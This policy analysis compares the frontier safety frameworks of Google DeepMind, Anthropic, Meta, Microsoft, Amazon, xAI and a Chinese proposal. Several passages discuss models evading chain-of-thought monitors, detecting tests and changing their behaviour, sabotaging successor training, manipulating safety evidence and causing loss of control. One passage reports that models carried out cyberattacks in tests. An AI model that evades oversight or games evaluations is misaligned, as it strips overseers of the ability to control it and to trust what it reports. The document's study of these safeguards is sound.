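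The other TCL covers stealth and situational awareness. Situational awareness is a model's ability to find and use relevant details of the setting it runs in, such as whether anyone is checking its work. Stealth is its ability to get around basic oversight. A model reaches this TCL if it has enough of both that, without further safeguards, Google DeepMind "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control".

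The phrase "cannot rule out" makes this threshold cautious, because doubt is enough for a model to meet it. The GovAI reviewer still called the definition vague because it doesn't specify which tests would resolve that doubt, and considered this arguably the most important TCL to get right.

### The procedures compared

| Step | At a CCL | At a TCL |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning evaluations | Yes | Yes |
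| Alert threshold below the level | Yes | No |
| Security of the weights | Recommended level, or whatever the company judges adequate | Whatever the company judges adequate |
| Residual risk assessment | Yes | Yes |
| Safety case | Yes | No |
| Approval before external release | Yes | Yes |
| Approval before high-risk internal use | For the research CCLs | For the stealth TCL |

Google DeepMind begins with a critical capability assessment before the first external deployment of a new frontier model. Staff run early warning evaluations, which test the scenarios from the threat modelling, and give the model the tools and computing power that real users would probably have. They repeat the full assessment for a later version only if it is materially more capable and the change could undermine the case for accepting its risk.

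Only CCLs have **alert thresholds**. The company sets each one slightly below its CCL, to warn that a model may reach the CCL before the next full assessment. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the alert threshold for cybersecurity but not the CCL, according to the model card quoted in ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*. When a model reaches an alert threshold, staff work out how close it is to the CCL and write a response plan, which in most cases will involve stronger safeguards. If they find that the model is still far from the CCL and its risk is acceptable, they may instead change the alert threshold.

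Alert thresholds and TCLs are easy to confuse because both come before a CCL. An alert threshold is a warning about a danger that the model doesn't yet pose, whereas a model at a TCL already poses a lesser danger, which the company has to deal with before release.

The next steps are much the same for both kinds of level. Staff build safeguards, such as further safety training, monitoring and identity checks, and try to break them. They then write a **residual risk assessment** for the planned deployment. They can consider how likely people are to attempt misuse and what would happen if someone defeated the safeguards. They can also consider the size of the release, because a private trial with a few users poses less risk than a public launch.

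Under version 3.1, staff add a **safety case** to the residual risk assessment at a CCL, and reviewers decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. In version 3, the safeguards assessment was itself a safety case, and reviewers decided whether it was adequate. The change allows one procedure to serve both tracked and critical levels, but it also makes the safety case one of several inputs.

The framework allows external deployment of a model that has reached a TCL or a CCL "only after" the "appropriate governance function" has found the residual risk acceptable. Reaching a TCL can therefore block external deployment as well as create a duty to report.

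The hypothetical model Linden, which can coach someone with a science degree through producing a known pathogen, could fall under either CBRN level. If staff concluded that the likely attacks would do significant but not severe harm, they would add safeguards against dangerous laboratory questions, test them, and ask for approval based on a residual risk assessment. If staff expected severe harm, they would also need a safety case and either Level 2+ security or an argument that less security was adequate. In both cases, Linden would not be released publicly until the approval decision was made.

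Google DeepMind may still update the assessment after approval and release, for example following an incident. Any material change to a safety case goes back to the reviewers.

### What happened to instrumental reasoning

The stealth TCL goes back to version 2 of the framework, in which Google DeepMind introduced two CCLs for instrumental reasoning, a model's ability to work out what would help it achieve an aim. The company was concerned about deceptive alignment, which it defined as the risk that AI systems purposefully undermine human control.

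At level 1, a model had enough situational awareness and stealth that, without safeguards, Google DeepMind couldn't rule out the model significantly undermining human control. The proposed safeguard was an automated monitor that would read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts. At level 2, the company couldn't rule this out even with the monitor running.

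Google DeepMind expected developers to justify deployment by showing either that the model was incapable of substantially undermining human control or that the monitor would catch any attempt to do so. The second argument used a "control evaluation", in which a red team tests whether the safeguards hold. If neither argument worked, the model had reached level 2, for which the company had no solution beyond further research.

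Version 3 kept both definitions almost word for word but called the whole section "illustrative only". Google DeepMind attached no security recommendations or conditions for accepting the risk. It described the monitor, which it had called an effective mitigation in version 2, as "one possible mitigation". A model could therefore reach a critical level without triggering any binding requirement.

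In version 3.1, the company turned level 1 into the stealth TCL, again with nearly the same definition. The requirements are now firmer, although the new label sounds milder. Google DeepMind must periodically assess the misalignment risk and approve the remaining risk before external deployment. The same applies to high-risk internal deployment, meaning uses by Google's own staff that could enable a severe threat, such as building the company's security infrastructure or automating AI research. The company promises to add safeguards, such as monitoring the model's reasoning, if internal use would be too risky without them.

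The company can also accept the risk if it judges a model "very unlikely" to have the propensities that would make it dangerous. This is reasonable in principle, because a model that could evade oversight may have no tendency to do so. But evidence about a model's tendencies comes largely from observing its behaviour, and a model with high situational awareness may detect when it is being observed. The evidence is therefore least reliable for the models this rule applies to.

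Nothing in the framework replaces Level 2. The next thresholds above the stealth TCL cover different abilities, namely accelerating and automating AI research. If a model learned to hide its intentions from the monitor but hadn't sped up AI development, it would remain at the TCL and need no safety case. A good residual risk assessment should still catch the problem, since reviewers can consider whether the model could get around its safeguards. But the framework no longer sets a point at which the company must recognise that monitoring has stopped working.

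Google DeepMind could not rule out that Gemini 4 Argon was approaching the stealth TCL, according to the executive summary quoted in thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*.

### What the rules leave out

Google DeepMind's misuse safeguards apply only to external deployment, so staff can use a model that has reached the cyber CCL without them. Google DeepMind considers its background checks and access restrictions sufficient against misuse by employees, but these don't address a model that misuses its own hacking skills. OpenAI lists safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use of a High cyber model. At Google DeepMind, a model's cyber skills alone would not require a comparable review, though reaching the stealth TCL or a research CCL would require one for high-risk uses.

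In version 3, the internal rule for the research CCLs applied to *large-scale* deployment, and version 3.1 changed this to *high-risk* deployment. The new wording fits the risk better, because a few copies of a model with control over security systems could do more damage than thousands that summarise documents. It also requires the company to judge for itself whether each use is high-risk.

Google DeepMind also has no set date for a full assessment of a model that it never releases. Under version 1, it planned to test models as training progressed, whether or not a release was coming. Now the only fixed deadline for a full assessment is the first external deployment. The company says it manages risk throughout development "as appropriate", so it may well test earlier.

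The company can also skip the critical capability assessment for low-risk external deployments, such as a trial with a small number of trusted testers. The reviewers must find that the risk would be acceptable even if the model had reached a TCL or CCL. If they assume a CCL, a safety case is also required.

The framework has no TCL for cyber or manipulation. A model that helped criminals carry out significant but not severe cyberattacks would need no approval under the framework. It might reach the alert threshold for the cyber CCL, and the company would then need a response plan, but the framework doesn't require a decision on that plan before release. Google's ordinary safety practices would still apply, and the company says it may add TCLs in other areas as its threat modelling develops. The omission is odd for cyber, because attacks vary widely in severity and moderate harm is already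 common.

The security condition on further development may be weaker than it looks. At every level, the framework says that the risk of further development is acceptable *if* the company considers the weights secure enough, whereas external deployment may happen *only after* approval. Read strictly, the security condition is sufficient for development to continue, but not necessary. The company may intend it as a real limit, but its promise in version 1 to put development on hold was clearer.

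Google DeepMind may consider other companies' models when it assesses misuse. Unlike OpenAI under its marginal risk clause, it doesn't have to announce that it has done so or stay more protective than the rival. It doesn't list rivals' models among the factors for judging deployment safeguards at the research and stealth levels. This makes sense because a model that undermines control inside Google is no less dangerous when a competitor has a similar one.

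Finally, the framework no longer names who makes decisions. In version 2, response plans went to bodies such as the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council, and the Trust & Compliance Council. Version 3.1 has a new section on governance, but *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* points out that it doesn't specify who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree. The company involves outside experts when it thinks this is appropriate. It aims to inform governments if a model at a CCL poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, but states no such aim for a model at a TCL.

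## What does Anthropic commit to when a model crosses a threshold?

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy a dangerous model without the safeguards its Responsible Scaling Policy required. It now promises to maintain certain protections and publish regular risk assessments. It has committed in writing to delay a model in only two situations, both of which depend on what its competitors are doing.

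### AI Safety Levels

Anthropic built the early versions of the policy around AI Safety Levels (ASLs). In version 1.0, a level meant both a class of models and the safeguards those models needed. Anthropic promised to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy, from October 2024, redefined an ASL as only a set of safeguards, according to the changelog in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). A separate list of capability thresholds determined when Anthropic had to apply each set. Anthropic could therefore strengthen its protection against one danger without moving the whole model into a higher class. ASL-2 was the standard for models that had reached no threshold. ASL-3 had a deployment standard to address misuse and a security standard to address theft of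 the weights.

Anthropic published a non-binding description of its planned ASL-3 safeguards at the same time. To prevent misuse, it would vet any partner that needed looser restrictions, screen requests and answers in real time, and run a slower check that passed suspicious conversations to a stronger model. It would also patch newly discovered jailbreaks quickly. To prevent theft, it would require more than one person to authorise access to the weights, and it would plant fake weights to expose intruders.

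Version 2.0 also relaxed some rules. A model that could survive and copy itself no longer triggered stronger safeguards automatically. Instead, Anthropic would test the model further and speed up its preparations. Anthropic also extended the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six, because it thought the shorter deadline had led to rushed work. It admitted that it had finished its latest round three days late and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability.

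By version 2.2, from May 2025, the policy covered these capabilities:

| Capability | What Anthropic required |
|---|---|
| Weapons help that could reach many users (CBRN-3) | ASL-3 safeguards |
| Substantial help for the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states | Safeguards beyond ASL-3 |
| Full automation of entry-level AI research (AI R&D-4) | ASL-3 security, plus a written case on misalignment |
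| Dramatic acceleration of AI scaling | Safeguards beyond ASL-3 |
| Cyber operations | Investigation, with no threshold |

In the written case, Anthropic had to identify the most immediate risks from models that pursue misaligned goals and explain how it had mitigated them.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would keep the risks below acceptable levels. If Anthropic had trained Linden, the hypothetical model with dangerous biological skills, the company would have needed ASL-3 safeguards before releasing it.

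Cyber operations were the exception, since Anthropic promised only to investigate them. The current version has no threshold for cyberattacks either.

Some of the requirements became easier to meet before Anthropic replaced them. In version 2.1, it dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it was building models at the level below. In version 2.2, it stopped requiring ASL-3 security to withstand sophisticated insiders. It argued that a universal jailbreak was more likely than theft to give many people access to an unguarded model, and that the main danger at AI R&D-4 was sabotage by the AI itself. The jailbreak argument has the same weakness as Google DeepMind's reasoning about theft, since one insider could steal the weights and pass them on.

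By early 2026, Anthropic found it difficult to tell whether its models had reached the AI R&D-4 threshold. It decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not, but said the judgement was more subjective than it would like. On 10 February, it nevertheless published a report on the model's potential for sabotage. Two weeks later, it rewrote the policy and made such reports central to it.

### What version 3 changed

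Under version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic no longer promises to keep the absolute risk from its models acceptable regardless of what other developers do. Its main reason is that if one careful company paused, the companies with the weakest protections might set the pace of AI development.

Anthropic has since revised the text four times. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, appears to be the newest. According to Zinner's newsletter article *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), the latest dated entry on Anthropic's policy page as of 12 November was a risk report from August.

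The core of version 3.4 is a table that lists, for each capability threshold, Anthropic's own plan and its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the recommendations unilaterally, but it expects to carry out its own plan regardless of what other companies do.

Even the company's own plan isn't fully binding. Anthropic describes that column as a summary of commitments it makes elsewhere, but some of the entries come from its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals it calls "not hard commitments". In other entries, Anthropic describes what it expects to achieve but says it can't guarantee the result.

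| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation to the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Non-novel chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve ASL-3 protections | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Novel chemical or biological weapons | Apply protections at least as strong to more uses, and advise policymakers | Make that argument for well-resourced groups too, probably with much stronger security |
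| Misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings | Report on capabilities, tendencies, monitoring and risk | Make a strong argument that AI systems won't commit sabotage that substantially raises the odds of a global catastrophe |
| Automated research | Pursue security research, comprehensive logging, alignment assessments and better red-teaming, and report on them | Make strong arguments about state-backed users, company insiders and the models themselves |

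The "strong argument" standard replaces Anthropic's older lists of required controls. Anthropic found such lists too rigid for future models, whose dangers it can't yet describe in detail. It still calls its current protections "ASL-3". The new standard resembles Google DeepMind's safety case and raises the same question of who decides whether the argument is good enough. Anthropic judges its own arguments for now, but it thinks that third parties should eventually judge those of all the leading developers, ideally under national regulation.

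Anthropic also doesn't quantify the harm it wants to prevent. It defines catastrophic risk by examples, such as existential threats and "fundamental destabilization of global systems". OpenAI's threshold of thousands of deaths is lower and easier to apply.

### Chemical and biological weapons

A model crosses the threshold for non-novel weapons if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain, and then deploy, chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. Anthropic's example of a basic background is an undergraduate degree in science or engineering.

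Anthropic says it will maintain its ASL-3 protections or better ones for such a model. These protections include classifiers at least as robust as the first set it deployed for this purpose, rewards for outsiders who find jailbreaks, and security controls. Anthropic may change the details but promises that the protection won't become weaker. It also expects to meet its recommendation to the industry, although it gives no guarantee because attackers adapt.

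This comes closest to a deployment gate in the current table. Anthropic doesn't explicitly say that it would have to delay Linden's release, but releasing it without ASL-3 protections would break a clear promise. The threshold is narrower than the previous one because it excludes radiological and nuclear weapons.

A model crosses the threshold for novel weapons if it can replace a world-leading specialist on a well-resourced team, such as one with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from leading universities. The team would normally need to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred such specialists to design and use a new weapon. The weapon must be capable of harm comparable to COVID-19 or worse. Anthropic measures the model's contribution against a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

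At this level, Anthropic commits to much less than it recommends. It thinks a developer's safeguards should make even a well-staffed and well-funded group unlikely to jailbreak the model reliably or cause a catastrophe with stolen weights. That would probably require security at about RAND's fourth level, which Google DeepMind recommends for a model that can fully automate AI research. Anthropic promises only protections "at least as strong" as ASL-3, extended to cover the most likely routes to a new weapon. It will also identify the most worrying of those routes and send policymakers recommendations for detecting and responding to them.

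For non-novel weapons, Anthropic adds that it expects to meet its own recommendation. It does not say this about novel weapons, where the attackers are more capable and a successful attack could be worse.

### Misaligned systems in high-stakes settings

An AI system crosses the threshold for misaligned systems when people rely on it heavily and give it extensive access to sensitive assets, and when it has a moderate ability to pursue goals on its own and to deceive. Together, these conditions must make it plausible that the system could carry out sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. The threshold doesn't require evidence that the system is inclined to do so.

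Anthropic expects this to apply first inside AI companies. A model that helps train its successor could interfere with the training or with the evidence staff use to decide whether the successor is safe.

The recommendation to the industry is that developers make a strong argument that such sabotage won't happen. While the danger is only plausible, it may be enough to argue that the models aren't capable of it. Later, developers will probably have to restrict what their models can access, review the code they write, monitor them, and produce evidence that they don't tend to deceive.

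In its own plan, Anthropic mainly promises to report its systems' capabilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the overall level of risk. It also expects to satisfy the recommendation, but doesn't guarantee this because future models may detect and manipulate tests. If it failed to satisfy the recommendation, its plan would require it to report the failure but not to withdraw the model from internal use.

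Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) contains a long argument of this kind. Anthropic claims that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, and that it would very probably have noticed severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour. It then argues that its monitoring and restrictions would probably prevent most of the harm from lesser faults. The report also covers an internal review before staff can use a new model, so Anthropic does more than this row of the table requires.

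In the same report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that AI models would tamper with an organisation's systems or decisions from "very low" to "low", according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026). The change followed tests in which several of its models carried out cyberattacks. Under Version 3.4, such a change has no automatic consequence.

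### The test for automated research

The automated research threshold covers AI systems that can fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields where rapid progress could threaten international security or upset the global balance of power. Anthropic names energy, robotics, weapons development and AI. For now, it tests only for AI research, which is easier to assess and could quickly lead to all the other dangers.

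Anthropic considers the threshold met if either of these is true:

- Its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five.
- AI progress has accelerated dramatically, for reasons that probably relate to the automation of AI research.

To establish dramatic acceleration, Anthropic must see, or expect to see, AI capabilities as a whole improve at double each of two baseline rates. One is the rate it would expect if AI contributed little to the research. The other is the fastest rate it has seen sustained over at least three generations of models without a substantial contribution from AI.

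Doubling the rate of progress means making two years of normal progress in one year. Suppose that, in a normal year, developers use three times as much computing power and their methods become three times as efficient. The two gains multiply, so the effective scale of training grows by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9. Over two normal years, it grows by a factor of 9 × 9 = 81. Doubling the rate therefore means growing by a factor of about 81 in one year, not 18.

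The example also shows why doubling researchers' productivity isn't enough to double the overall pace of progress. If computing power still grew only threefold in the year, methods would have to become 81 ÷ 3 = 27 times as efficient. That is three normal years of improvement (3 × 3 × 3 = 27), so AI would have to triple the pace at which methods improve.

Anthropic must also find it plausible that automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. Finally, it must find it likely that progress would accelerate even more if the trend continued. This last condition is included because the threshold is meant to detect the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of better AI systems.

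The definition has changed repeatedly. In version 3.0, Anthropic wrote about compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one, which could mean either faster progress or more productive researchers. Anthropic chose faster progress in version 3.1. In version 3.4, it decided that the threshold would not be met if AI tools merely kept progress at a constant rate, even if progress would have slowed to half its usual pace without them.

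That exclusion fits the aim of catching runaway acceleration. But a company in this position would already depend on AI for half of its progress, and its staff might struggle to check the work. Only the threshold for misaligned systems, which depends partly on how heavily people rely on AI, would cover that danger.

Once the threshold is met, Anthropic plans five things:

- Complete ambitious research projects on protecting its systems from the world's best-resourced attackers.
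- Keep central logs of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for security threats and for suspicious behaviour by staff or models.
- Assess its models' behaviour systematically, partly by studying their internal workings.
- Become better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug bounty programmes put together.
- Publish Risk Reports on its progress, reviewed by at least one independent expert party.

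Anthropic's recommendations to the industry go further. A developer should be able to argue that even a state-backed team won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using its products or stealing the weights. It should be able to argue the same about its own insiders, including the chief executive. It should also show that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own, while allowing for the possibility that AI systems have manipulated the evidence. Anthropic plans to work on all three problems but doesn't promise to solve them before it trains or releases another model.

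### Risk Reports

Much of the current policy depends on Risk Reports, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months. Each report describes Anthropic's models and activities as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. It must cover every publicly available model. It must also cover internal models whose risks from misalignment or automated research significantly exceed those in an earlier report, and any model Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

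For each threat, Anthropic sets out the evidence and its safeguards, then estimates the absolute risk that remains. It must discuss whether it has crossed the threshold and explain why the benefits of its models justify the risks. Where relevant, it must also discuss whether it meets its own recommendation to the industry, so readers can see where Anthropic thinks its safeguards fall short of what safety requires.

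Anthropic must also use the reports to disclose noteworthy departures from the safeguards it described in the previous report, missed roadmap goals, and decisions to use powerful models internally between reports. It can change a safeguard as long as it tracks and reports the change, and it "should make a strong attempt" to avoid a lasting increase in risk.

If Anthropic publicly deploys a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has analysed in public, it must publish a separate analysis at that time rather than waiting for the next Risk Report. If an internal model poses significantly higher risks from misalignment or automated research, Anthropic has 30 days after recognising the increase to publish an analysis. Staff could therefore use such a model for several weeks before outsiders learned of the higher risks.

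The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, approve each report and decide on any development or deployment plans that follow from it. The officer also approves relevant decisions about individual models. They can hold a model back, but the policy doesn't set a level of risk that requires them to do so.

Anthropic must follow a stricter procedure if it finds that AI systems like its own pose a high absolute risk across the industry and it justifies continuing largely on the grounds that it adds little to that risk. It must then compare its safeguards with its competitors', explain the benefits of continuing, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees Anthropic's public mission, must both approve the report.

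Anthropic may redact the public version to protect trade secrets, privacy or public safety, or for legal reasons, but must disclose that each redaction exists. At least 200 employees receive the full text. Before version 3.4, every employee with regular clearance was supposed to receive it. About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside review of whether it followed its procedures, but not of whether its decisions were sound.

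### When outsiders must review a report

Anthropic must obtain an external review when a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and the report's redactions are significant. A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes it crosses the automated research threshold. Redactions are significant if they prevent a reader from meaningfully judging whether Anthropic's conclusions are right. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also demand a review of any report.

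The reviewers must have relevant expertise and no financial interest in Anthropic, and the Trust must approve them. They receive an almost unredacted report and publish their view of its reasoning, conclusions and redactions. Anthropic asks for their comments within 30 days. An unfavourable review doesn't block anything, though Anthropic says it wants the reviewers' judgements to carry significant weight with the public and its own staff.

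A weakness of the automatic requirement is that it depends on Anthropic's own conclusion about whether it has crossed the threshold. If Anthropic wrongly decided that it had not reached automated research, it would not be required to have outsiders check the report.

In its August 2026 report, for example, Anthropic estimated that progress had accelerated by less than a factor of two. METR reviewed the section on automated research as part of a wider assessment, with access to a private version of the report and other internal data. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

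### Roadmap goals

Anthropic sets public goals for security, safeguards, alignment and policy in its Frontier Safety Roadmap. It can change these goals, but says it will try not to lower them simply because it can't meet them. It has to report the goals it misses, and hopes this will push different parts of the company to cooperate on safety work that competes with commercial priorities.

One goal Anthropic set in February 2026 was to find jailbreaks more effectively than the hundreds of participants in its bug bounty programme. The deadline was 1 January 2027, and Anthropic had only "moderate confidence" of success. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that Anthropic completed the goal on 6 October 2026. The company had built an automated system for attacking its own safeguards and compared the results with bug bounties on its biological weapons classifiers.

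The roadmap can therefore lead to real work, which in this case came early. But Anthropic set the goal, ran the comparison and judged the result itself. If it had missed the goal, it would have had to explain why publicly, but it would not have had to delay a model.

### When Anthropic must delay a model

The remaining duties to delay are in Appendix A of version 3.4, which covers three scenarios:

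| Scenario | What Anthropic must do |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or will imminently develop one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same | Delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can make such an argument | Delay as needed until it matches or exceeds those competitors' overall reduction of risk |
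| It has strong evidence that a competitor uses a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying anything |

These rules limit what Anthropic gives up by being careful. It can wait without falling behind when it has a clear lead, and if its competitors are all acting safely, meeting the same standard won't put it at a disadvantage.

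These commitments don't cover a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, although Anthropic gave that situation as its reason for rewriting the policy. Anthropic could still choose to stop. Since version 3.1, the appendix has included a statement that Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances to make its models safer.

Both duties to delay also apply only to highly capable models, and a model counts as highly capable only if it reaches the threshold for automated research. A model that could replace a world-leading weapons specialist but had not reached that threshold would trigger neither duty. Anthropic would still be committed to the protections in its own plan.

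### After the research threshold

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the automated research threshold. Zinner reports that Anthropic based this on the models it expects to build and its overall rate of progress, not on its current models. A day earlier, Anthropic had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to have met the threshold, although the company was uncertain.

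The two statements are compatible, but they make the consequences harder to determine. The five measures in Anthropic's plan now apply, including independent review of its Risk Reports. But the detailed rule on reviews and the duties to delay refer to a highly capable *model*, which Anthropic may not have yet. Version 3.4 also gives no deadline for the five measures. Anthropic said in the filing that it was still evaluating the implications.

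The duty to delay when Anthropic has a clear lead could apply before such a model exists, since it covers models that Anthropic will "imminently" develop. But Anthropic would need clear evidence that no competitor was close behind. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that only a few months often separate the leading American companies.

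On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve future ones. Anthropic had also postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to at least January, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Version 3.4 requires neither step. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes Anthropic's actions as voluntary and says the company hopes to formalise them over time.

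## Which capabilities block a release at one company and not at another?

Almost every developer has rules about models that could help people make biological weapons, but few have rules about models that could manipulate people. In December 2025, METR listed the dangers that twelve frameworks covered. Eleven included biological or chemical weapons, ten included cyberattacks and six included automated AI research. Only Google DeepMind and Nvidia included manipulation. Only Magic, which builds coding models, named autonomous replication, meaning a model's ability to copy itself and keep itself running.

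A framework can list a danger without setting a threshold that triggers any action. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks, all except those of Cohere, Naver and Nvidia. Meta and Microsoft have since published new versions of their frameworks that cover more dangers.

### Meta

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, dated 7 April 2026, replaced the company's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025. The new framework covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and, for the first time, loss of control. Meta defines loss of control as a situation in which people can no longer direct, modify, contain or shut down an AI system and have no feasible way to regain that ability.

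Meta starts with catastrophic outcomes, such as the spread of known biological weapons to people with little skill, and works out scenarios that could lead to them. A model reaches the high threshold if deploying it could "substantially contribute" to one of these scenarios. It reaches the critical threshold if development alone could do so, for example because someone might steal the weights or the model might act on its own inside Meta. It is also critical if deploying it would "uniquely enable" a scenario and Meta can't mitigate the risk in the planned setting.

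At both levels, Meta may deploy the model only after validating safeguards that reduce the risk to that of a "moderate or lower" model. At the critical level, it must also meet that standard before continuing development.

In the 2025 version of Meta's framework, the main test was whether a model would uniquely enable a scenario, which Meta defines as being the essential controlling factor. The new test only requires the model to be a material factor, so more models should reach the upper thresholds. Meta also softened the instructions for those thresholds, from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations" at high, and from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations" at critical.

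Meta's announcement, *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), calls the new framework "more rigorous". That is fair for the thresholds and for the reports Meta now promises to publish with its models. It is less convincing for critical models, whose weights Meta promises to protect only as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable". The high level has no such qualification. The second definition of critical is also awkward, because it describes a risk that Meta can't mitigate, yet Meta tells staff to deploy with mitigations. The instruction makes sense only if Meta changes the planned deployment setting, for example by keeping the weights private instead of publishing them.

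Meta applied the rules in July 2026, when its model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the high threshold before mitigation. Meta (2026) reported that its safeguards had reduced the remaining risk in every area to moderate or lower, and it released the model. A high rating therefore delays a release at Meta until the company has built and validated the safeguards.

Meta gives more figures than most developers do. Its testers give a model ten attempts at each of a set of simple hacking exercises. If the model's success rate reaches 75% in any category, Meta provisionally rates it high and doesn't deploy it until staff have run harder tests. Those tests would confirm the rating if, for example, the model completely took over a realistic corporate network without setting off any of the standard alarms.

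In Meta's example of acceptable safeguards for biology, the model must refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time on BioTIER, a test of dangerous biological questions, and at least 40% of the time when testers use typical jailbreaks. Meta may raise these figures for riskier models, but a 40% rate is weak evidence that safeguards have made a dangerous model as safe as one without the dangerous ability.

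Meta's loss-of-control rules cover losing the ability to evaluate a model before deployment and losing the ability to monitor it afterwards. Meta chose these failures because many paths to catastrophe involve them, while the final harm is hard to predict. A model could trigger the rules by doing the work of a senior AI research engineer, by recognising tests and changing its behaviour to pass them, or by evading its monitors. The last two abilities count even if Meta only can't rule them out with reasonable confidence.

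Meta lists nuclear and radiological weapons, autonomous replication, and control of physical machines such as drone swarms as "emerging" risks. It plans to study them but has set no thresholds that would block a model.

### Microsoft

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) tracks five capabilities: help with CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, advanced autonomy (including AI research), loss of control and harmful manipulation. The version that METR surveyed in December 2025 did not include the last two. OpenAI's document on its legal duties has the same title as Microsoft's framework but is unrelated to it.

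Microsoft first screens its most advanced models for general abilities such as scientific reasoning, planning and software engineering. It does this at several points during training, before deployment and then at least every six months. Only models that do well get deeper tests for the five tracked capabilities. This saves effort, but it could miss a model with ordinary general abilities and unusual skill in one dangerous field. Microsoft intends to move towards screening for the dangerous capabilities directly.

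Microsoft uses the deeper tests to rate each capability low, medium, high or critical. A model rated high or critical needs further review and safeguards, and Microsoft then tests it again. The rating must fall to low or medium before release. Microsoft promises that if it finds a risk it can't sufficiently mitigate, it will pause development and deployment until its methods improve.

The second round of tests resembles the post-mitigation score that OpenAI abandoned in 2025, and jailbreaks can make both misleading. Microsoft's adversarial testing should catch some jailbreaks, but the final rating still combines how capable the model is with how well its safeguards work.

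### Amazon and xAI

Amazon published its Frontier Model Safety Framework for the Paris AI summit of February 2025. It has three thresholds, and each one blocks public deployment until Amazon has put appropriate safeguards in place:

- **CBRN weapons.** The model gives expert-level, interactive instruction that enables a non-expert to reliably produce and deploy a weapon.
- **Cyberattacks.** The model enables someone with roughly an undergraduate's knowledge of hacking to find new, high-value vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation.
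- **AI research.** The model can replace human researchers and fully automate the research, development and deployment of frontier models that pose severe risks.

Amazon's senior leaders review the safeguards and decide whether to release the model. In January 2026, Krishna, Memelli and colleagues tested Amazon's Nova 2.0 Lite for the same three dangers.

Amazon's ban on public deployment suits its first two thresholds better than its third, which covers automated AI research. A model that can replace Amazon's researchers is most dangerous while doing that work inside the company, where the ban has no effect. Amazon also has no earlier threshold for AI research, so a model that did most of the research but still needed a few people would not trigger the ban.

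xAI, the developer of Grok, relies more on numerical limits. Its Risk Management Framework covers malicious use and loss of control. In the August 2025 version, xAI said it would deploy a system only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries. The system also had to be dishonest less than half of the time on MASK, a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs when someone pressures it to lie. METR found conditions for halting deployment in xAI's framework, but none for halting development.

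Outsiders can check a numerical limit more easily than a phrase like "sufficiently minimize". But these limits apply to how a system behaves in a test, and a developer who knows the test in advance can train a model to do well on it. The limit on dishonesty is also lenient. Meta's example of acceptable behaviour in models with certain advanced abilities is similarly lenient, requiring a score of at least 40% on MASK.

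### Red and yellow lines in China

In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute that trains its own models, and Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation in Beijing, published the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, a proposal for developers in general. It sets a red line at an intolerable level of risk and a yellow line below it as an early warning. Developers may deploy a model as usual if it is below the yellow line. If it is between the lines, they should strengthen safeguards and control who can use it. If it is beyond the red line, they should suspend development, deployment or both.

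The yellow line restricts a release as well as giving a warning, whereas an alert threshold at Google DeepMind only leads to further analysis and a response plan.

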